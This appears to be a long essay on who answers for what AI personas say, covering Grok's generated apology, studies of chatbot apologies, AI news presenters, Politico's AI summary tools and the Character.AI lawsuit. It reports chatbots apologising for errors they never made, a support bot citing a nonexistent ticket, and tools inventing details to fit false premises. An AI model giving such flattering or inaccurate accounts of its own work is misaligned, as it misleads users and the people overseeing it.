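Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, argued that nobody should treat posts like Grok's apology as official statements, because a language model tends to write what the questioner wants to hear. According to the subtitle, letting Grok be its own "spokesperson" lets xAI avoid responsibility. Techdirt complained that reporters had mistaken generated text for a corporate admission when there was no evidence that xAI thought anything had failed. The Present Age essay suggests that the headlines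 should instead have reported that xAI had answered the allegations with "Legacy Media Lies".

It is easy to mistake Grok's apology for an admission. On the day Orland's article appeared in Ars Technica, another article there opened by saying that Grok had "admitted" making the images, although it later explained that a user had requested the apology.

Critics are right that the apology Grok wrote on request wasn't a real one, but their usual reason, that Grok isn't sentient, would also rule out genuine apologies. A bank's automated letter isn't sentient either, yet it can convey a real apology if the bank has decided to send one. Nobody at xAI is known to have decided to issue Grok's apology. The company could have adopted it afterwards by confirming what it said, but there is no sign that it did.

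Even if xAI answers for Grok's posts, Grok's apology doesn't count as xAI's, because a company can cause harm with words it never approved but can't make a commitment with them. Grok's false post about Campact put the association's reputation at risk whether or not anyone at xAI had read it. An apology is worth something only if whoever stands behind it intends to act on it. A company may therefore have to answer for a false statement in a generated apology, such as a claim that it is reviewing its safeguards, without getting any credit for the apology.

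It is less clear how much the headlines helped xAI, because journalists kept asking questions, governments opened investigations, and X restricted the feature within about ten days. The headlines served readers poorly. CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, but Wired reporters found it still producing such images the following Tuesday.

xAI could have prevented much of the confusion. In July, "we" on Grok's account meant the company. Around New Year Grok itself used "we" in a reply to a user, according to Futurism's *Buck Stopper*, so the pronoun no longer told readers who was speaking. A company can publish its own statements from a separate account. It can also set up the persona so that, when someone asks for the company's position, it links to the latest official statement or says that there isn't one.

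### When a persona should admit a mistake

The best reply to the critics is that a ban on all admissions by personas would leave some customers misled in ordinary conversations. Suppose a shop's bot gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning goods. No spokesperson is reading the chat, and a correction next week may come too late. The persona should say at once that its answer was wrong and give the right one.

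*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots cannot apologise, but part of its reasoning supports this reply. Someone can use Orion's belt to show a friend part of the sky without believing in Orion the hunter. Similarly, people can treat a chatbot's output as if it were an assertion and then check it against the world. Pretending that a chatbot has apologised has no such use, because it only leads people to imagine things about the chatbot. On this view, it is useful for a persona to say "the limit is 30 days, not 60", but not to add "I feel terrible about the confusion".

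The admission also has to be true, but chatbots often apologise for whatever a user complains about. In one of the philosophers' examples, a user opened a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer the other day had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry", although the user hadn't said what the answer was. A persona should check its earlier answer against the company's records before admitting a mistake, and stand by the answer if the records support it.

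### What an apology consists of

Magnus and colleagues summarise the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology. They include an accurate account of the facts, acceptance of blame by someone with the standing to accept it, a commitment to reform, and sincere feeling. Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology can lack several features and still be genuine.

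For a public persona, five parts matter most, and different speakers can perform them.

| Part | A persona can | The company must authorise | Only people can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting the fact | Identify its false answer and give the right one, if it can check a reliable record | A public statement of what went wrong and how many people it affected | Decide what is true when the records conflict |
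| Explaining the cause | Pass on an explanation that staff have confirmed | The release of logs, instructions and test results | Investigate, and explain their own decisions |
| Accepting responsibility | Name the responsible company | Acceptance of responsibility in the company's name | Accept blame for a choice, and regret it |
| Repairing | Correct the answer in the conversation and open a ticket | Refunds, or a decision to honour the false answer | Settle cases that no rule foresaw |
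| Promising change | Describe a change that staff have already made | A commitment to future changes | Carry out the changes and judge whether they worked |

Personas most often overreach in the second row, because they ordinarily have no record of what caused their earlier answers. The last row is also risky, because a persona can write "I'll be more careful next time", but somebody else has to change its instructions or documents. Magnus and colleagues add that even if a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement doesn't come from any decision that the apology expressed.

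Companies have no feelings either, but they can spend money, change their products and be taken to court if they break their word, and the people who run them can feel regret. *The Organizational Apology*, a guide for managers, says that senior leaders should express candour, remorse and a commitment to change after a serious wrong.

Measured against the table, xAI's July statement did well on the fact, the repair and the promise. It was weaker on responsibility because it explained what the code had done, not what anyone should have done differently. Grok's note of 31 December admitted a fact that people could check on X, but the rest of the note needed someone at xAI to back it.

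### How people respond to a chatbot's apology

An early experiment tested whether an assistant should take the blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), Mahmood, Fung and colleagues had 37 people, mostly young women, shop with five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant misunderstood an ambiguous word, for instance confusing a hair bow with an archery bow, and then corrected the order. One didn't apologise. The other four apologised either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or put it on "the engineering team".

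The serious assistant that took the blame scored 4.26 out of 5 for likeability, and the one that didn't apologise scored 3.81. Participants were less willing to use the assistant again when it apologised seriously but blamed the engineers (3.24) than when it didn't apologise (3.81). Each gap is about half a standard deviation. The type of response had a large overall effect on likeability (partial eta squared 0.175) and a medium one on willingness to use the assistant again (0.087). Partial eta squared measures the share of variation in ratings associated with the experimental condition, and researchers usually call 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

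The unpopular apology blamed a system update by the engineers, much as xAI did in July 2025. That explanation is an admission when the company gives it, but it sounds like an excuse when the persona does, even if it is true.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare three kinds of chatbot apology, two at a time. One was a bare "I'm sorry", one explained the cause of the error and one expressed sympathy, and the same correction followed each. Each participant made nine choices across three kinds of error. Participants preferred explanations overall and when the chatbot had given the wrong time for a booking. They preferred sympathy when it had made a sexist career suggestion, partly because some read an explanation about biased training data as an excuse. They had no clear preference when it had invented an academic reference.

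Participants were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented reference than after the wrong time. The type of error had a modest effect (partial eta squared of about 0.04, calculated from the published test). Each extra point on a seven-point scale measuring how much participants wanted to understand and control chatbots raised the odds of choosing an explanation by about 22%.

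Companies shouldn't conclude that their personas ought to explain every mistake. The explanations were true within the story because the researchers wrote them. A live persona would often have to guess, and users would probably like a plausible guess as much as a true explanation.

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, showed 512 people in China a conversation in which an AI doctor gave doubtful advice about fish oil. The doctor then either took the blame, saying it had retrieved inaccurate information, or blamed the user for telling it too little. The experiment also varied whether the doctor offered detailed advice or warm reassurance, and whether it looked human. Participants regained more trust when the doctor took the blame. When it blamed the user, reassurance worked better than detailed advice, so warmth may partly make up for an unfair excuse.

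An apology can also change whom people hold responsible. In a Taiwanese master's thesis, *AI: "It's My Fault" or "It's Not My Fault"?*, Liao (2026) had participants judge a mistake made by a team of humans and an AI. Four versions of the scenario varied how much power the AI had and whether it took the blame when it apologised. In every version, participants held the AI more responsible and its human teammates less responsible after the apology, even when the AI had blamed something else.

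In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four accidents involving generative AI. Of these mock jurors, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the AI.

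In 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than all of it going to the company. Nobody in these cases apologised, so the link with Liao's result is an inference. But if a persona's apology draws blame towards the AI, and jurors then move part of that blame to the victim, saying "I take full responsibility" could increase the blame on the person the persona misled.

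### Trust that nobody has earned

Apologies by machines don't reliably restore trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted seven earlier studies of robots that apologised. Three found that the apology repaired trust, three found that it didn't, and one found that it damaged it. In Liao's experiment, trust in the AI also stayed below its starting level.

An apology can work even if the machine has not improved. All the assistants in the shopping experiment made the same kind of mistake and corrected it in the same way. Yet participants rated the serious assistant that took the blame 4.22 out of 5 for intelligence, and the equally serious one that blamed the engineers only 3.61. Wording alone produced this gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues found that a human appearance also helped their AI doctor regain trust, though appearance does not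 improve the quality of medical advice.

So an apology can restore trust that a persona doesn't deserve. This matters little for a wrong booking time but more for medical advice, where somebody who had rightly become suspicious might stop checking. A persona deserves more trust after an error only if the error has become less likely, as shown by a confirmed fix and repeated tests.

Sometimes an honest acknowledgement should lower trust. If the shop's records conflict, the persona ought to tell the customer not to rely on either deadline until a staff member replies. A company that chose its apologies by customer satisfaction scores might well delete that warning.

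### Two sample acknowledgements

Take again the shop whose bot told customers they had 60 days to return goods when the limit was 30, and call it Fernhill. Once the persona has checked the policy, it could write:

> Earlier in this chat I told you that you had 60 days to return your order. That was wrong. Fernhill's current returns policy gives you 30 days. I can't tell you what caused the mistake. Fernhill is responsible for the answers I give. I can't decide whether it will accept a later return, so I have opened ticket 4471, and a member of staff will reply by noon tomorrow.

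The message repeats the false answer so the customer notices the change, and it names the policy so they can check the new figure. It doesn't explain why the error happened, because the persona would be guessing.

The sentence about responsibility names the company because the persona can't compensate anyone, and because "I take full responsibility" might draw blame away from the people who can. Customers may like this wording less. Ashktorab and colleagues ask how users would react if a chatbot blamed the company that deployed it, but they didn't test this.

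The ticket brings in someone who can authorize an exception. Google's *Be accountable for errors*, a guide for designers, similarly recommends letting users reach a person. The software must open the ticket before the persona mentions it, since Facebook's support agent once gave a customer the number of a ticket that didn't exist. Staff must also have agreed to the deadline. The message leaves out "I'm sorry", which a shop could add as a courtesy, but a longer expression of sorrow would describe feelings that nobody has.

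When staff have found the cause, the shop could publish this and email it to the customers it can identify:

> From 3 to 11 March, our chat assistant told some customers that they had 60 days to return an order. The limit was 30 days. We are sorry. We changed our policy in February but left an old copy in the assistant's files, and we didn't test its answers afterwards. That was our fault. We will accept returns for 60 days on everything you bought from us on those dates, whether or not you used the assistant. We have removed the old copy. From now on we will test the assistant after every change of policy and list any errors on this page.
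>
> Ruth Adeyemi, head of customer service

The statement gives the dates and both deadlines, as any correction to customers should. "We are sorry" is appropriate because people wrote it and can mean it. The explanation names two things staff failed to do, whereas xAI's account of a "code path" left readers to guess who had made the mistake. If a supplier was partly to blame, Fernhill can take that up with the supplier without making customers wait for the outcome.

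The offer also protects customers the shop can't identify. The promise is specific enough for an outsider to notice if the shop breaks it. A named manager signs so that customers know who is responsible for keeping it, much as one of Cursor's founders apologised personally for its support bot. The chief executive should sign if someone has been seriously injured.

The statement should appear on the shop's own page and in its emails, not as a message in the assistant's voice. If a customer asks the assistant for a more heartfelt apology, the assistant should give them a link to the statement.

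## AI news presenters, Politico's AI summaries and the duty to correct

A shop like Fernhill corrects its assistant's mistakes largely by choice, but British newspapers and broadcasters must correct theirs under codes that predate AI presenters. News is therefore a good test of how much a standing duty to correct helps when software writes the words or reads them aloud.

An AI news presenter is a persona that delivers a script in a generated voice, usually with a generated face. Unlike a chatbot, which writes a new answer for each customer, it says the same words to everyone. The company making the programme can therefore choose whether to have someone read the whole script beforehand.

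### From script to synthetic face

In summer 2026 Mirage, a New York company that makes AI video tools, ran a 24-hour news channel on X with four invented anchors. Mirage said its facts came from an international news agency, whose reports and footage it licensed. The company built its scripts around the footage, matching each line to a shot. A speech model read the script aloud, and a video model called Avatar X generated an anchor saying it. Other software added tickers, captions and a clock. Anthropic's Claude models managed the whole production, which cost about $50,000 in AI usage charges.

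The hard technical problem is keeping the anchor's face the same. A model can produce a convincing person for ten seconds, but over twenty minutes the features tend to drift until the anchor looks like somebody else. Mirage ran the channel mainly to show that its own model could avoid this.

The anchor's face has little to do with accuracy. A speech model can mispronounce a name, but most false statements will enter earlier, in the agency's report or the script, or appear in a caption beside the anchor. Mirage's automated checks looked for frozen frames, sound out of step with the picture, badly timed sentence endings and footage the company had no right to use, so a false sentence could have passed all of them. Staff caught factual errors by reading the draft scripts, and were surprised by how many they found, according to Konrad (2026), in *I Went On An AI Show*.

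Konrad, a journalist, was also a guest. Mirage built an avatar of him from his past interviews and wrote its lines, which he approved before the broadcast. If the avatar said something false about his business, he would share responsibility because he had approved the lines.

In October 2024 OFF Radio Kraków, a channel of the public radio station in Kraków, Poland, relaunched with three AI hosts, each with a name, an age and a biography. One of them "interviewed" Wisława Szymborska, a Nobel Prize-winning poet who had died in 2012 and so could not give her approval. The station had planned to run the experiment for up to three months but ended it after about a week of protests, mostly over the human presenters who had lost their work.

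Channel 4, a British broadcaster, deliberately deceived its audience with an AI presenter. In *Will AI Take My Job?*, shown on 20 October 2025, the presenter seemed to be reporting from several places. At the end it told viewers that it didn't exist and had never been on location. IBC, which covers the broadcasting industry, reports that the AI fashion brand Seraphinne Vallora generated the presenter for Kalel Productions, the company that made the film. So at least three organisations were involved, but most viewers would have associated the presenter only with Channel 4.

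The closing announcement was in effect a correction, but it reached only those who were still watching. Anyone who had switched over after ten minutes went on believing that a reporter had visited those places. Louisa Compton, Channel 4's head of news and current affairs, said the stunt showed "how easy it is to hoodwink audiences" and that the channel would not make a habit of it. Mirage took the safer approach and labelled every frame as AI-generated. Konrad credits the label with preventing any serious misunderstanding about what viewers were watching, though it didn't show whether a particular sentence was true.

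### Two mistakes in 24 hours

Two errors got past Mirage's staff. A caption identified a woman at a protest as the President of the United States, and another segment used somebody else's name for a retired shepherd. The first was in a graphic, and Mirage doesn't say whether an anchor spoke the second, but they are the best-documented errors in a programme with AI presenters. No well-documented case has surfaced in which an established broadcaster's avatar said something false and the broadcaster then corrected it.

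Mirage says it corrected both errors publicly on X within the hour. Konrad describes on-air corrections, which may be the same ones, since the channel ran on X. Either way, this was much quicker than New York City's handling of its chatbot.

A fast correction can still miss the people who saw the mistake. More than 50,000 people tuned in to Mirage's channel, but the average viewer stayed for about a minute, so someone who saw the wrong name at ten past three had almost certainly left by four o'clock. An on-air correction works much better on a nightly bulletin, where many of the same viewers return the next day, than on a channel that ran only once.

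The error about the shepherd needed the correction more. Most viewers know who the president is and could see that the caption was wrong, but hardly anyone could have known that the astronomer had a different name.

### Whom viewers trust, and whom they blame

People say they don't much want AI presenters. In a six-country survey published in 2025 by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 62% with news made entirely by humans. Only about a fifth were comfortable with an artificial presenter or author, while more than half accepted AI that corrected spelling and grammar. Respondents were judging the idea of an AI presenter, and some people may react differently to one they have watched for a month.

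Mirage's viewing figures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A one-minute visit is short, but people also leave human livestreams quickly, and many viewers came only out of curiosity. Mirage thought that novelty had attracted people but the storytelling hadn't kept them. Some of the most common complaints were about voices that stressed every sentence equally, which is a problem with delivery rather than trust.

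*Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) cites another Reuters Institute study, in which 83% of 918 British journalists were strongly concerned that AI would damage public trust in journalism. This figure measures journalists' fears rather than public trust itself, and journalists also have jobs to lose.

There is less evidence about blame. Research published by the BBC in 2025 found that when an AI assistant gets a news story wrong, people blame the news provider as well as the company that made the assistant, even if the assistant introduced the mistake. Nobody seems to have studied whom viewers blame when an AI presenter gets a story wrong. They would presumably blame a broadcaster at least as much for the mistakes of a presenter it put on air itself as for those of another company's assistant. Some might put part of the blame on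 the presenter, as about a third of the mock jurors in the accident experiment did with the AI.

### Who owes the correction

Most British newspapers and magazines belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which handles complaints under the Editors' Code. Publishers must take care not to print inaccurate or misleading information, and must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, a statement on IPSO's site, IPSO standards policy officer Steigenberger writes that the Code applies to everything a member publishes, "whatever tools are used in its creation", and that responsibility always rests with the publisher.

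Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, has similar rules for the channels it licenses. Broadcasters must report news with due accuracy, where "due" means appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme. They should normally acknowledge and correct significant mistakes in news on air, quickly and at a suitable time. *Dispatches*, the series that included Channel 4's film, is current affairs, not news, but a separate rule forbids factual programmes from materially misleading their audience.

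Under either code, then, a British news organisation would have to correct its AI presenter's errors, even if a supplier had generated the face and a news agency had supplied the wrong fact. It could raise the error with the supplier or agency later. Mirage was outside both systems, because a New York company streaming on X is neither an IPSO member nor an Ofcom licensee. It corrected its errors voluntarily.

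These duties are easier to trigger than most of the legal claims in the earlier cases. A significant inaccuracy needs correcting even if the journalist was careful, and a reader can complain without having lost any money. But the complainant gets no compensation. IPSO can require a newspaper to publish a correction, and Ofcom can order a broadcaster to air one and fine it for serious breaches.

The codes don't specify who should read out a correction. Human newsreaders routinely announce mistakes made by editors or reporters, and viewers don't take this as an admission of personal fault. An AI presenter could likewise say "On Tuesday we gave the wrong name", provided the newsroom had decided to issue the correction. Viewers who heard the mistake from a familiar presenter may be more likely to notice the correction if the same presenter reads it.

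A correction still depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and newsrooms mostly rely on human review for that. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics, describes the strain this puts on editors. Sannuta Raghu of Scroll, an Indian news site, said that editors now have to check closely copy they would once have published comfortably. The resulting fatigue led Scroll to limit how much AI-assisted material its staff have to review. The article also cites a working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, in which participants in three studies, 1,372 in total, adopted an AI's answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong.

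The EU's AI Act gives newsrooms another reason to say that an editor has looked at a text, because it exempts AI-written text from one of its labelling duties if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, doubts that this will mean much in practice. She told the Reuters Institute that it is "very easy" not to open the sources behind a nearly finished piece.

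### The contract at Politico

American newspapers have no equivalent of IPSO. The best-known ruling on AI errors in an American newsroom came from a labour dispute at Politico, a political news company owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. The dispute concerned two tools that wrote text under Politico's brand. Neither had a name or a character that readers talked to, so neither was a persona, but both published text that nobody in the newsroom felt responsible for.

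The PEN Guild, the union for Politico's journalists, ratified its first contract with the company in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Under another clause, the use of AI to assist with newsgathering must be "in compliance with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight", as quoted in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*. The clause defines newsgathering broadly enough to include collecting and organising information.

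The first tool, Live Summaries, covered the Democratic National Convention in August 2024. Staff learned of it about an hour before it went live, according to technology journalist Brian Merchant's report, quoted in Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly*. The tool soon misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother. Somebody took the entry down, but no editor published a correction.

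Politico used the tool again for the vice-presidential debate between JD Vance and Tim Walz. Merchant says it repeated Vance's words about "illegal immigrants", a term Politico's writers may not use. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) gives the union's example of barred language as "criminal migrants", and also says that a summary attributed political actions to the wrong people. Breaking a house style rule is much less serious than getting a fact wrong, but a copy editor would probably have caught the phrase, so it is fair evidence that nobody had edited the text.

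Accounts differ on how much control editors had. According to the union, the arbitrator found that the summaries appeared without human editing and outside the normal publishing system, in the most prominent part of the homepage. MediaPost's *AI Fail* describes a tool called LETO that was under editorial control but updated its summaries too fast for editors to keep up. Both could be true if editors could remove an entry but saw it only when readers did. That arrangement works poorly for live politics because a summary gets most of its readers in the first few minutes.

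### A report on the Basket Weavers Guild

The second tool, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico had developed it with a company called Capitol AI for subscribers to Politico Pro, its expensive service for policy professionals. A subscriber typed in a topic and got a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's journalists, without an editor seeing it first.

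Staff tested the tool by asking what two invented organisations were lobbying Congress about. According to *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025), the tool answered that the Basket Weavers Guild was worried about a data privacy proposal and that the League of Left-Handed Plumbers supported a tax deduction for tips. The test is a little unfair, since few real subscribers would ask about an organisation that doesn't exist. But it shows that the tool would accept a false premise and supply the details, which matters to a lobbyist who only half remembers the name of a rival group.

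The other errors are more worrying because the questions were ordinary. An early report referred to the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, the American abortion ruling, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022 and Politico itself had broken the news that the Court was going to do so. Ariel Wittenberg, a reporter who chairs the union, asked for a report on the effects of President Biden's oil policies and told Merchant that every policy in it was Trump's.

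Wittenberg's report also cited real articles by her colleagues. A subscriber who noticed the mistake might conclude that those reporters couldn't tell the two presidents' policies apart. As in the defamation cases, the people harmed are outside the conversation.

Politico's product team corrected some of the errors that the newsroom reported, including the one about *Roe v. Wade*, according to Tani. Nobody has described Politico notifying subscribers who had already received a wrong report. Notifying them would have been fairly easy if the company had kept the reports, because everyone who used the tool had an account.

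### "Outside the newsroom"

The two sides met before an arbitrator on 11 July 2025. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) quotes a report by Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication on the future of journalism, which obtained the transcript. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, was asked whether he would publish some of Report Builder's faulty output as articles. He replied that the material "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no". But he argued that the newsroom's standards didn't apply to the tool, which was "outside the newsroom", because the product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output.

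MediaPost quotes another of his answers: "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article." This argument has some merit. Report Builder wrote a new text whenever a subscriber asked, so no editor could have read each one in advance, and Politico prominently told users that the tool was still in beta testing. Management also compared it to a search engine for Politico's reporting and said it didn't replace any journalist.

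The comparison with a search engine is unconvincing, for much the same reason it failed Google in Munich. A search for Biden's oil policies would have returned articles that people had written and edited, whereas Report Builder wrote a page and a half of its own and listed the articles at the bottom as support.

Schatz said that the standards didn't apply because editors had no role in the tool. That argument is circular, because the union's complaint was that the contract required human oversight and the company had provided none. Failing to provide oversight doesn't release a company from a duty to provide it. Aesthetify, the German beauty-treatment company, had similarly tried to argue that what its chatbot did was not the company's own conduct.

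Staff can also oversee an AI tool without reading every answer. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, runs a chatbot called Chat Migrante that draws only on selected official sources and the organisation's own journalism, the Reuters Institute reports. The supplier runs automatic tests regularly, and staff evaluate the chatbot every two weeks. Politico charges for Pro subscriptions, which could help pay for similar testing of Report Builder. A fortnightly test with questions like Wittenberg's would have found the problem quickly.

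### The ruling and the shutdown

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025, finding that Politico had introduced both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. He also found that the company had not corrected factual errors or supplied missing context in Live Summaries, and that Report Builder's "glaring errors" would not have met newsroom standards. He wrote that AI was the clear winner if the goal was speed, but that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that he called some of Report Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd".

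Most public accounts of the ruling rely on a summary by the union, which won. The summary is probably reliable on the main findings, because the company didn't dispute them. In a statement to staff reproduced by Ponsford, Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision and would follow through on it. They also said the company must adapt quickly to AI and did not plan to be "left behind", but they didn't mention any of the errors.

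The ruling binds only Politico and its union, and it interprets the wording of one contract. NewsGuild calls it an important precedent for the whole American news industry, while Wang (2025), a Harvard law student, describes it more modestly as one of the first rulings on whether journalists can enforce AI protections they have bargained for. Other unions can copy the clause, and other employers now know that an arbitrator has taken it seriously. The ruling would be much less help to a newsroom whose contract merely encouraged responsible use of AI.

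After the ruling, the two sides still had to agree on a remedy. Following months of talks in 2026, the company agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union dates its first grievances to August 2024. Report Builder didn't yet exist as a product then, so those grievances must have been mainly about the summaries. The dispute over the summaries took well over a year to produce a permanent remedy.

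Shutting down a tool stops it from repeating its mistakes, but the announced agreement does not correct the errors either tool had already made. A subscriber who had used Report Builder to help brief a client on Biden's oil policies would learn from the agreement only that the tool was being shut down.

That subscriber also had no claim in the arbitration, because the company's duty to provide human oversight came from its contract with its journalists. The subscriber could in principle have sued for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, though the warning about beta testing would have weakened the case.

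The journalists were in a much better position to act because they knew the subject, could test the tools every day, and had a union to pay for the case. They also had a personal stake because the errors appeared next to their work. Amos Laor, the union's lawyer, argues that a newsroom's ethical standards are part of its journalists' labour rights because their reputations depend on those standards.

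A union's interests only partly match a reader's. Politico said that customizable summaries were its subscribers' most requested feature and that subscribers were thrilled with the early results. Some subscribers would probably have preferred a more accurate Report Builder to none. But the union was negotiating for its members, who also had jobs to protect, and it considered permanently ending both tools the best possible outcome. In a newsroom without a union, nobody would have had the right to bring the case.

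### The line that disappeared from the Sacramento Bee

No editor checked the output of Politico's tools before readers saw it. McClatchy, which owns newspapers across the United States, does use human reviewers, but they seem to have missed an error. Its Content Scaling Agent rewrites reporters' stories at different lengths and for different audiences. The tool runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to a Northwest Labor Press article quoted by Phillips in *AI, meet CBA*. McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review.

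In April 2026 one of the company's papers, the Sacramento Bee, used the tool to rewrite a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a congressman who later resigned. CJR reports that one sentence mixed up what different accusers had experienced. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version, as McClatchy's policy requires, but missed the mistake. When somebody noticed it, the newspaper removed the sentence without publishing a correction, which CJR calls an apparent violation of company policy.

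Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, gave a different account. He said the journalists had confirmed before publication that the article was factual, and that an editor later changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a particular statement.

If Farmer is right, the paper only clarified an ambiguous sentence, which newspapers routinely do without telling readers. But the two accounts are similar, because a reader who can't tell which of four women said something may well attribute it to the wrong one, and that is a significant mistake in a story about sexual assault. The four anonymous witnesses would also risk being identified if they demanded a correction. A short note that an earlier version had been unclear about who made the statement would have been appropriate under either account.

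The case also weakens the idea that human review solves the problem. The reporters knew the story better than anyone, and CJR suggests that the tool gave them the extra task of searching a machine's copy for mistakes they would never have made themselves. It is hard to reread your own story attentively when the words are slightly different. The tool has also mixed up the days of the week in the Bee's evening roundups, so a reviewer has to watch for trivial errors as well as serious ones.

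Other publishers have varied widely in how much they explain when they remove AI-related material. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) shows a page on which the Guardian says only that it took an article down "for editorial reasons", while the Australian site Crikey explained in an article why it had retracted a piece written with AI help.

The New York Times went further in 2026, after it falsely attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The correction explained this and added, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." CJR calls the correction humiliating, and fear of such humiliation is probably the main reason other editors prefer to delete a line quietly. But readers who had repeated the quotation could learn from the correction that Poilievre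 never said those words.

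## Character.AI's companion characters and who was sued for them

A companion character may tell one person for months that it is real, in a conversation nobody else reads. That makes its false statements harder to trace than a false quotation in a newspaper, where editors can find out which sentence was wrong and where it ran.

People use companions for friendship, romance and play. Someone can check a help desk's answers against a refund policy or a fare table, but a companion talks largely about itself and the user, and its life story is usually fiction. More people may also be involved in making a companion. On Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, users write most of the characters, as Dupré explains in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A user supplies a name, a description and a definition, and can share the character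 with strangers. The company's language model then writes the character's side of every conversation. Users had made more than 18 million characters by early 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

### Garcia's case against four defendants

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, and became withdrawn and deeply attached to one of them. He died by suicide in February 2024. His therapist had not known he used the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, later testified to the US Senate about constantly available chatbots whose memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

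In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), came early in the case, as did the ruling in Starbuck's suit against Google. It takes Garcia's allegations as true, so it doesn't establish what any defendant did.

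According to the complaint, the app has its origins at Google, where Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched their app about a year later. Google began supplying the company with specialised computing in 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

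| Defendant | Role alleged | Outcome in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies | Built the model and released the app to minors despite knowing the risks | Had to answer claims including product liability, negligence and deceptive practices |
| Shazeer and De Freitas | Designed much of the model and controlled the company | Stayed in the case for the time being, but could challenge the court's power over them again |
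| Google | Contributed technology and computing while knowing of the dangers | Had to answer claims that it supplied a component and knowingly assisted |

The founders remained defendants on a narrow procedural ground. Garcia conceded that Florida courts had no ordinary power over them, but argued that the company was merely their "alter ego". Running a company isn't normally enough to make its founders personally liable. Garcia would have to show that they had dominated the company completely and used it for an improper purpose, and that this had caused the harm. She alleged that they had set it up to bypass Google's safety rules and had left behind "a shell of a company" when they returned to Google. Conway gave her time to look for evidence.

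Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, however, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and the combination causes the harm. Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, because Google had made that technology publicly available. But Garcia also alleged that the app's own model had originated at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have run without Google's chips.

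The claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. On knowledge, Conway cited allegations that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers LaMDA posed to users. This is a thin basis, because Google could have known that LaMDA might mislead people without knowing that another company's later app was defective. The evidence of help was stronger, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies, whereas Twitter, in a case the US Supreme Court decided in 2023, had given terrorists only the accounts it gave everyone. A developer that rents out the same model to thousands of customers on standard terms would therefore have a better defence than Google had.

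Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law sets a very high standard for outrageous conduct, and in any case the conduct was directed at the son, not his mother.

### Where design ends and speech begins

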